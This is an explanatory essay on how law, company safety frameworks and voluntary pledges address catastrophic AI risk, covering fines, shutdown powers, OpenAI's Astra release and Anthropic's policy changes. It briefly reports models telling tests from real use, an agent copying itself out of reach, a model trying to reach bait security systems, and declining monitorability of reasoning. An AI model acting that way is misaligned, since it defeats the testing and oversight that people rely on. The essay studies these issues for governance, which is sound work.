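In the simplest model, a fine deters a company if the size of the fine multiplied by the probability of punishment exceeds what the company gains from breaking the rule. Under the AI Act, a developer of general-purpose models can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*).

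A fine of three per cent of a year's turnover is about 11 days of sales. If a developer thinks the regulator has an even chance of catching it, the expected cost falls to between five and six days of sales. A company that values a month's lead over its rivals at more than that has a financial reason to risk breaking the rules. This estimate leaves out damage to the company's reputation and the Commission's power to restrict a model's access to the market, which could cost far more than the fine.

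Capped fines are also poorly suited to catastrophic harm. The cap is the same whether a neglected safeguard leads to nothing or to mass casualties, so the penalty cannot grow with the damage, and a penalty imposed after irreversible harm cannot undo it.

Regulators can partly address catastrophic AI risk by punishing developers who fail to take precautions, before any harm occurs. They can fine a developer for skipping a test or concealing an incident, just as police stop drunk drivers who have not hit anyone. This works well for precautions that lawmakers can specify in advance, but less well for dangers that nobody has yet thought to test for.

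Licensing goes further because it requires a company to get permission before it acts. Even some in the industry now want a step in this direction. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

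A licence's value depends on how good the tests behind it are, and some models can distinguish tests from real use. A check at release would also have missed the summer's intrusions, which happened before release. Requiring a licence to train or run a model internally would cover them, but it would put officials in charge of ordinary research decisions.

Emergency powers, the last resort, let an authority order a shutdown without first winning a long case, but someone must be able to carry out the order. A company can switch off a model on its own servers, but it cannot recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded, and it may not be able to find a copy that an AI agent has made elsewhere.

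### Politics and regulatory capture

Some of these remedies were before the US Congress in 2026, but none had become federal law by the end of November. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached a full House vote by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

Supporters in the Senate tried to pass two AI bills by unanimous consent, which skips the usual debate but fails if a single senator objects. John Kennedy, a Republican senator, tried this in September for an AI Emergency Button Act and failed, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). On 29 September, the day AI executives signed the voluntary White House accord, a Republican objection stopped a bill for mandatory safety reviews. The Democratic senator Mark Warner promised to keep pursuing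 that bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). Neither bill lost a vote on its merits, so the failures are better evidence of how easily a few senators can block a bill than of how many oppose it.

The most developed proposal in the House is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced on 23 July with cosponsors from both parties. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by the size of the developer. It would also set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state laws. In November Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a revised outline, which would create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department.

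Faisal (2026), in *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights*, blames Congress's delay in regulating AI on committees competing to lead rather than on policy, but the proposals also raise a real disagreement over whether federal law should override state law. An earlier draft by Trahan and Obernolte would have suspended state rules for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), and a safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A weak federal law that displaces stronger state laws could protect the public less than no federal law at all.

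Even a legislature that acts may write the rules that the regulated industry prefers. The economist George Stigler gave the classic explanation of this problem, known as regulatory capture, in 1971. A rule can cost a single company a great deal, while each citizen has only a small stake in it, so the company works harder to shape it. Capture can happen without bribery, because a regulator may depend on the industry for information, staff and a sense of what is practical.

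Influence over a single clause can be enough to weaken a law. For example, a bill might let the government block a model only after proving in court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This power would seem strong, but the government would need evidence held mostly by the company it wants to stop. A clause requiring the developer to show that its model was acceptably safe would put the burden of proof on the party with the evidence.

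Industry can also influence rules more subtly, through the movement of experts. By the time *Trust but Verify* appeared, one of its writers had joined Anthropic and one of its advisers, Dean Ball, had joined OpenAI. Another writer had joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports from developers. These moves don't show that anyone slanted their conclusions, but they do show how small the pool of specialists is. A regulator that banned everyone with industry ties might struggle to hire at all.

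Corporate support for regulation is hard to interpret. Microsoft wants governments to build on industry's existing practices while "retaining authority over requirements". This could produce better rules sooner, or rules that suit the companies whose practices became the model. Public drafts and regulators who can afford their own experts make regulatory capture less likely, but companies would still have an incentive to seek it.

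#### California's attempt to move first

States do not have to wait for Congress. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a review of California's AI safety rules, and on 18 November the state published its recommendations. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises them:

- The state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, which would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment.
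- Companies would have to report more incidents and develop verified ways to shut down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

The shutdown power is meant for cases in which a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong (Johnson, 2026, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). The proposals address several weaknesses in existing law because they cover models before release and let the state act before a court has assessed the damage.

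The recommendations are not yet law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Legislators introduced several AI bills on 7 December without waiting for him to take office, and Mowshowitz (2026) examines two of them in *RTFB*. AB 1 would strengthen the state's existing frontier AI law. SB 27, which is more aggressive, would limit the computing power that companies devote to AI research and development and let the government change the limits over time. Mowshowitz supports both bills but expects some very good objections to SB 27.

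The governor's order and the bills came less than three months apart, which is fast for a legislature. But Kuang (2026) points out in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order revived parts of a bill that Newsom had vetoed in 2024, including the "kill switch". California had already drafted this power two years earlier and returned to it only after a series of alarming incidents. Congress could also override whatever the state now passes.

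### Which limits belong to law itself

Some limits on AI law are political and would disappear if a legislature had the votes for the strictest law it could draft, while others would remain. With those votes, blocked bills and committee rivalries would no longer matter, and the legislature could raise the fines, narrow the research exemption and require a licence before training. The political limits account for much of what went wrong in 2026, including the absence of any American power to stop a dangerous release.

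Other limits would remain after reform. Legislators would still have to write general rules for systems that do not exist yet, and Collingridge's dilemma would still leave them short of evidence. Their inspectors would know less than the developers, and their orders would have no direct force in other countries or against copies that nobody can find. Reform could partly fix slow rule-making and regulatory capture. A legislature can cut a five-year process to one year, but not to the few weeks in which a company can revise its own policy. It can pay regulators better, but they will still need to learn from the industry.

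Private measures share more of these lasting limits than their supporters sometimes suggest. A company's safety framework, like a law, has to define danger in advance, and an outside auditor knows less than the developer and has no legal power to demand documents. The real advantages of private measures are speed and reach across borders.

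## Companies' own safety frameworks and release decisions

A developer can revise its safety framework within weeks, and the framework covers the company's laboratories and customers in every country. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first framework that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 developers that have published a safety framework.

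### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea behind these frameworks and later joined Anthropic, described it as an "if-then commitment" in a 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment. If a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place, and will delay release or training until it has them. Companies can agree to this without agreeing on how soon the danger will arrive. A company that doubts AI will ever help anyone build a weapon loses little by promising to add safeguards if it does.

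Karnofsky also hoped to create pressure inside companies. He explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a company has a strong reason to build certain safeguards in time if it has said that training a model without them is unsafe.

A framework usually has six steps:

1. The company names a dangerous capability, such as helping people make biological weapons.
2. It sets a threshold. Anthropic's lowest biological threshold, for example, is significant help to people with only a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree.
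3. It tests new models to find out whether they have reached the threshold.
4. It applies the safeguards that the threshold calls for, such as filters on dangerous questions and protection against theft of the model.
5. Somebody decides whether the safeguards are good enough for release.
6. The company reports what it found, often in a "system card" published with the model.

### From test to release: GPT-6 Astra

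OpenAI went through all six steps with its model GPT-6 Astra in August and September 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to The Decoder, a model that reaches the "High" threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too.

A model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when a person gives it only a broad goal.

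On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra. In later tests, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model turns known flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had only recently become public. During that test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led exercises, it broke out of a browser's protected area and gained full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that Astra was the company's first Critical model.

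The safeguards had to deal with malicious users and with the model acting against instructions. In a test of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in 12. If attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds would be:

1 − 0.915ⁿ

This comes to about 51% after eight attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also uses filters and monitors suspicious accounts more closely, so the figure is not an estimate of the actual risk. But it shows why refusals alone are a weak defence against an attacker who can keep trying.

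OpenAI tested whether the model would exceed its instructions by giving it extremely hard tasks and leaving nearby security systems as bait. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach the bait in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. The company judged the safeguards sufficient and published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a staged release that began with selected organisations and reached paying users over the following days. At first, only a small group of testers had access to the strongest cybersecurity functions.

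The system card also reported a substantial decline in how well monitors can follow the model's written reasoning, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026). OpenAI was relying on that kind of monitoring to catch Astra if it misbehaved.

The process did delay OpenAI's work and cost it money. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company reported pausing reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Monitoring added about 20% to the cost of running the models it covered. This is good evidence that a developer will sometimes delay commercial work for safety.

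The Astra case is weaker evidence that the framework caused the delay, because the two-week pause followed the Hugging Face intrusion, which did not involve Astra. The framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused the Astra work that fell short of its new controls and let other work continue. Whether this complied with the framework depends on when OpenAI had "specified" the safeguards, which only OpenAI could judge.

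### What would stop a developer

The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind follow the same basic steps but differ in how firmly they bind the company. Anthropic's policy gives a role to a Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying it out, and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose members have no financial stake in the company. Google DeepMind relies on a "safety case", a structured, evidence-based argument that a model's risks are acceptable.

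| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would stop training or release? | Inadequate safeguards, if Anthropic has a clear lead or if all its close rivals have contained the risk | Inadequate safeguards: at High, OpenAI holds back release; at Critical, development too | Lack of an approved safety case, which holds back broad release |
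| Who decides? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group | An internal governance body |
| How may the policy change? | The same two people propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Trust | Leadership decides, after advice from the same group | Google publishes a new version, as it has done three times since 2024 |

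Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to delay in only two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. The first is when Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, which will rarely be true with OpenAI and Google so close. The second is when every competitor at that level can show that it has contained the risk and Anthropic cannot match them. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. In other cases it would "strongly consider" a pause, which leaves the choice to management.

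Anthropic's policy faced a test in November. One of its thresholds concerns AI that automates AI research. Anthropic considers this threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, with two years' progress in one, and automation is a plausible cause. If computing power and efficiency together normally bring a ninefold gain each year, doubling the speed would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year.

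On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met this threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic believed, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model had not met the threshold by itself. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that models from July had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

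Under the current policy, this threshold calls for closer monitoring of internal development, ambitious security research and outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, but it does not require a halt. Anthropic's earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was stricter and publicly committed the company not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

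Less is clear about Google DeepMind's policy. ConductAtlas, which tracks company policies, reports that an internal body must approve a safety case before any broad release. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent commentary, calls the new governance section thin and notes that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

### How the promises changed

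OpenAI and Anthropic both loosened their promises because of competition. In April 2025, OpenAI said it would consider releasing a model that posed a critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one, according to Fortune (2025). In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective.

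Fortune also reported that OpenAI had previously refused to release anything above "medium" risk and would now release high-risk models with suitable precautions. This change is smaller than it sounds, because a dangerous model with excellent safeguards could have passed under either version of its framework. In the 2023 version, OpenAI rated the risk that remained after safeguards, while in the 2025 version it rates the capability first and then judges whether the safeguards are sufficient.

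Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it replaced its commitment not to train or release models without adequate safeguards. Its policy now separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful developers would lose the ability to do safety research and benefit the public. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

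Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, supports the change and thinks some of the old requirements distorted Anthropic's safety work. He points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy, and had warned that it might do so if rivals made no similar promises, but he accepts that it let people believe it was "binding ourselves to the mast". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, argues that honesty about constraints is better than commitments the company won't follow, but raises the concern that other developers will use the update as an excuse.

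Anthropic's argument has some merit, because a pause by one company would do little if rivals took its place. But the same argument applies to almost any promise that would put a company at a disadvantage, and an if-then commitment is of little use if the company drops it when its condition is close to being met. The new policy describes Anthropic's likely behaviour more accurately, but it gives outsiders less to hold the company to.

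Anthropic offered more disclosure in return. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, in which it must explain why the benefits of its models justify the remaining risk. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress. In October 2026, for example, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reported that the company had reached a goal for automated testing of its safeguards almost three months early. The same month, it announced plans to produce a policy by 15 January 2027 on the pace of AI development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

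Companies have both loosened and tightened their security requirements. In May 2025, Anthropic stopped requiring its third-level security standard to withstand sophisticated insiders, eight days before it first applied that standard to a model. It reasoned that widespread access to an unguarded model was more likely to come from people tricking the model than from a theft, and that few employees could steal one. In April 2026, Google DeepMind raised its security standard for misuse risks and added measures against insiders.

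The companies also disagreed about whether their frameworks should cover manipulation. OpenAI removed it from its framework in April 2025 and left it to its terms of service. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation that September, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. In May 2026, OpenAI addressed manipulation again in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to show how it meets new laws in California and the EU.

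OpenAI has strengthened its handling of models before release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, praised its attention to models that misbehave while the company uses them internally. The commentary also argued that the framework was not much of a commitment, because OpenAI did not say how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI began to rewrite the framework after the Hugging Face intrusion.

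In November, OpenAI published safeguards for research, internal use and outside release. It now trains models in offline environments, and the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. A separate mechanism can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order (日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026)). These measures are specific enough for an inspector to check, unlike a promise to keep risk acceptable.

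### How the frameworks compare with other industries

The most detailed comparison comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (December 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, drawn largely from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. For each score, the study gives quotations, its reasoning and suggestions for improvement.

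Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also combined the best score that any company had achieved on each criterion. A company that copied all these practices would score 54%, three times the median.

The gap was widest for governance, meaning who decides and who checks the decision. The best existing practices would earn 75% on governance, but the median score was 20%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. If a company promises to keep risk "acceptable" without giving a number or clear test, it is hard to show that the company has broken its promise.

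Stelling and colleagues warn that written commitments may not reflect what companies do. A company may ignore a good policy or take precautions it never wrote down. The study also scores whether a commitment is present rather than how good it is, and the scoring involves judgement. It came out before Anthropic's 2026 rewrite and OpenAI's new safeguards, so it cannot show whether those changes helped. Nobody yet knows whether companies with higher scores have fewer dangerous incidents.

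### Who inside the company can say no

Safety teams know the models best, but they work for managers whose plans they may need to oppose and who can dissolve them. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team to work on controlling very advanced AI and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later, after both of the team's leaders had resigned.

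Internal auditors are better placed in principle, because they check whether the company follows its own rules and, in well-run firms, report to the board. But seven of the 12 frameworks in the SaferAI study scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having a dedicated senior risk executive was also zero.

Anthropic has more of these oversight procedures than most companies. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and if a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one board member must receive it. The board gets a quarterly update on such reports. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. At least 200 employees receive the complete risk reports. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance received them, but Anthropic concluded that some of the information was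 too sensitive to share with so many people.

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer usually make the decision on a risk report before the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust learn of it. But the board and the Trust must both approve the report in advance if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks. The Trust can also demand an outside review, and since April 2026 the reviewers have needed its approval. Its strongest power, though indirect, is that it can elect a majority of the board. Under the Trust's original 2023 design, however, a large enough majority of shareholders could change its powers without the trustees' consent.

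At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order safety measures, including halting a release, even when the company's own thresholds would allow the release. OpenAI accepted this arrangement in 2025 in agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, which makes it a hybrid measure. Among the internal checks at the three companies, the committee's authority is the clearest power to stop a release against management's wishes.

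There seems to be no public case of either body using its powers to overrule a commercial decision. OpenAI's accounts of the Astra delays mention no intervention by the committee. Directors may have privately persuaded managers to change a decision, and managers may avoid proposals they expect a board to reject, but outsiders cannot count such cases.

The best-known attempt by an AI company's board to assert its authority failed. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board. The dispute was not about a particular release, so it is only indirect evidence about release decisions, but it suggests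 that a board's legal power means little if the staff and investors can take the business elsewhere.

### Restricting access

A company that considers a model too dangerous for general release can still give it to selected users. This is a private measure when the company chooses the users, sets the conditions and can change either without breaking any law. Limited release lets defenders use a dangerous capability before attackers have it, but only while others lack a similar model and nobody gets around the restriction.

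In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability. Anthropic said the model could find thousands of unpatched flaws across every major operating system and browser. Anthropic gave around 40 companies access through Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair flaws in their software first. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* reports that an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to an outside vendor's systems to reach the model on the day of the announcement. If so, the restriction depended on the security of Anthropic's partners.

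It is hard to say how much harm the restriction prevented. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Defenders therefore had a head start of about two months, which was enough to repair many urgent flaws but not to replace old software that nobody maintains.

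Anthropic's policy does not include hacking ability among its capability thresholds, so no if-then commitment required the company to withhold Mythos. Its management chose to withhold it. This supports SaferAI's warning in an unexpected way, since it shows that a company can act more cautiously than its documents require.

In the second case, the companies restricted knowledge rather than access to a model. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, disclosed that while testing unreleased models, each company had separately discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government before publishing the statement, and they are withholding their methods and the names of the affected algorithms. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the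 public and did not affect newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their own move to those standards to the first half of 2027.

Outsiders cannot judge the danger without details that would also help attackers. Britain's cybersecurity agency has provided some independent confirmation. After a briefing from the US government, it said that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use (The Record, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*).

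The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. The companies' statement announced no pause, though they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favoured careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. Two companies had already found weaknesses separately, and a third could do the same and would be free to publish them.

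## Public safety pledges and whether companies keep them

A company can revise its own safety framework whenever its management agrees, but dropping a promise it made alongside its rivals in front of a president or prime minister is more awkward. Governments have relied on this awkwardness since 2023 by asking developers for voluntary commitments, which are public promises that carry no legal penalty of their own if broken.

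### How a promise can bind without law

A pledge gives the public a standard for judging a company's conduct. If a company has promised to let outside experts test its models, a journalist can ask who the experts were and what they found. But the promise has to be specific enough that the company could clearly break it, such as a promise to publish a safety framework by February. The White House obtained a vaguer promise in 2023, to advance AI safety research, which almost any laboratory could claim to have kept.

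Breaking a clear promise can embarrass a company, but the embarrassment changes its behaviour only if outsiders notice the breach and people the company needs, such as customers, staff or investors, care enough to act. Customers also need an alternative, which they lack if every developer breaks the same promise.

A broken promise may also become evidence in a deception case. In 2014 the messaging company Snapchat settled US Federal Trade Commission charges that it had misled users by promising that their messages would disappear. No law had required disappearing messages, but the settlement put Snapchat's privacy practices under outside monitoring for 20 years. In such cases the commission must show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and that it mattered to their choices.

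Pledges about catastrophic risk fit this test poorly. Companies make them to governments rather than to buyers, and few people choose a chatbot because of its developer's precautions against biological weapons. Most pledges also describe what a company intends to do, so the company can later argue that circumstances changed. A regulator must also want to bring the case. In September 2026, President Trump left the Federal Trade Commission off his list of agencies that would deal with misuse of frontier models, as Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. There seems to be no public case of a regulator punishing a developer for breaking such a pledge.

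### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect model weights (a model's internal parameters) from theft, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to label AI-made images and sound, publish what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and support work on problems such as climate change.

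The July text covered only models more powerful than any on the market at the time. A company behind the leaders could therefore have signed it without having to do anything until it had a model more powerful than GPT-4. The September text closed this gap by covering any model more powerful than the signatory's own best one.

According to GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, the companies promised to release model weights "only when intended" but did not explain how they would decide when to do so. Tech Policy Press called the commitments vague on accountability, enforcement and timelines. The companies also promised to keep them only until regulations covered substantially the same issues, which could take a long time in the United States.

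The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, were more specific. Signatories agreed to assess risks throughout a model's life and set thresholds for severe risks, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #36*. They also agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The number of signatories later rose to 20.

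Even so, the Seoul text left companies a good deal of discretion, because they promised to assess risks before and during training only "as appropriate". *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) lists details that would make this promise easier to check, including where the computing cluster is, how the developer secures it, and how many weeks evaluators will have.

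The deadline had some effect. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford reported from Paris that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 were releasing frameworks, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind published updates. Stelling and colleagues counted 12 companies with published frameworks by December 2025, so at least eight of the 20 signatories still had none ten months after the deadline. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, speakers in Paris emphasised the benefits of AI rather than its risks, which left less pressure on companies without a framework.

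In China, 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments in December 2024 through the state-backed China AI Industry Alliance. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that the companies promised to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards, including checks on alignment (whether a model pursues the aims its developer intended). An update in July 2025 extended the commitments to cover the misuse of AI in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed.

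The promise to assess models before release partly repeats Chinese law, which already requires a security assessment for many public AI services. But the law mostly concerns content and ordinary security, so the promises on alignment and frontier misuse go further. It is hard to know whether companies have kept these promises. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking ability and self-replication but did not publish the results.

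### What the compliance studies found

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments. It broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point on a question only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised.

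Two researchers scored all 480 cases separately and agreed on 363, or about 76%. The whole team then discussed the rest. They attribute much of the disagreement to the wording of the commitments. Customers and journalists, who haven't studied the commitments as closely, are unlikely to agree more often on whether a company kept them.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of large AI developers, averaged 74%, while the other companies averaged 41%.

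The scores for individual promises varied even more:

| Promise | Companies with public evidence (out of 16) |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Report uses for which their models are unsuitable | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information about risks through a forum | 7 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
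| Test models for every kind of risk on the list | 2 |
| Give trust and safety teams real resources or authority | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

The security of model weights was the weakest of the eight commitments. Eleven companies scored zero on it, and the average was 17%. (One passage of the study gives 22.9%, but the scores of the individual companies work out at 17%.)

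An earlier MIT Technology Review survey had a similar result. Its reporter asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the survey found progress on testing and watermarking but less on sharing information and public reporting.

The SaferAI study by Stelling and colleagues is the nearest equivalent for the Seoul commitments. It measured companies' safety frameworks against good risk management rather than the Seoul text, so a company could keep its Seoul promise and still score badly.

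### What public documents can show

Scoring companies from their own documents is fair in one respect, because every company controls the evidence and can improve its score by publishing more. The scores reliably show what companies have disclosed to the public about their pledges, but they are much less reliable as evidence of what companies do internally.

Some scores are probably too low, because the companies agreed to publish proof of compliance only in the commitment on public reporting. A company with excellent defences against theft may have good reason not to describe them. But each of the three tests on weight security was met by at least one company, so at least a little disclosure is possible.

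Other scores are too high. Fourteen companies received full marks for labelling AI-made images and sound, in many cases because they made no products that generate either. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a helpful step even when the company did something else that undermined it. Meta, for example, earned the child-safety point for working with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

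The scores also cannot show whether the pledge changed signatories' behaviour. The first group of signatories averaged 69% and the second 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the promises better. To measure the effect of signing, researchers would have to compare signatories with similar companies that never signed, or compare signatories' conduct before and after they signed.

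### Which promises companies keep

Even with those limits, the record shows that companies usually keep promises that take little money or effort and help sell the product. Every signatory reported what its models could do, which it would have wanted to advertise anyway. Each also earned the point for joining an information-sharing forum just by belonging to a US government consortium. Labelling scores were high even among the eight companies that make images or sound, which averaged 84%. Six of those eight sit on the steering committee of the group that writes the main industry standard.

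Companies have a much worse record on promises that let others create problems for them. Only two companies could show that their safety teams had real resources or authority, and only two had arrangements to share non-public information with the government.

Companies scored an average of 34% on the commitment to reward outsiders for reporting flaws, and eight scored zero. This is better evidence of broken promises than the lower score on weight security, because a reward scheme has to be public to attract reports, so secrecy cannot explain a missing one. Such schemes are also cheap for companies of this size. Wang and colleagues also cite research which found that company policies can discourage outside researchers, who may fear legal action for probing a model.

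Anthropic's retreat from its strictest commitment suggests that companies are least likely to keep promises that would put them behind their rivals. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, argues that a company that spends more on safety releases its models later and loses customers, and may then lose the investors who pay for its computing power. If so, competition is most likely to make companies break the promises that matter most for catastrophic risk.

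Companies seem more likely to keep pledges that have clear wording and a deadline. Nearly all of the largest American developers met the Seoul deadline for publishing a framework, a single document that anyone could look for. It is less clear whether they would have met a deadline for something expensive.

### A testing agreement that the public cannot read

In June 2026 Trump ordered officials to create a system for reviewing frontier models before release. According to Just Security, he had withdrawn an earlier draft in May, hours before he was due to sign it, because of concerns that it could slow American companies in their race with China. On 4 August OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies agreed to the resulting framework at the White House.

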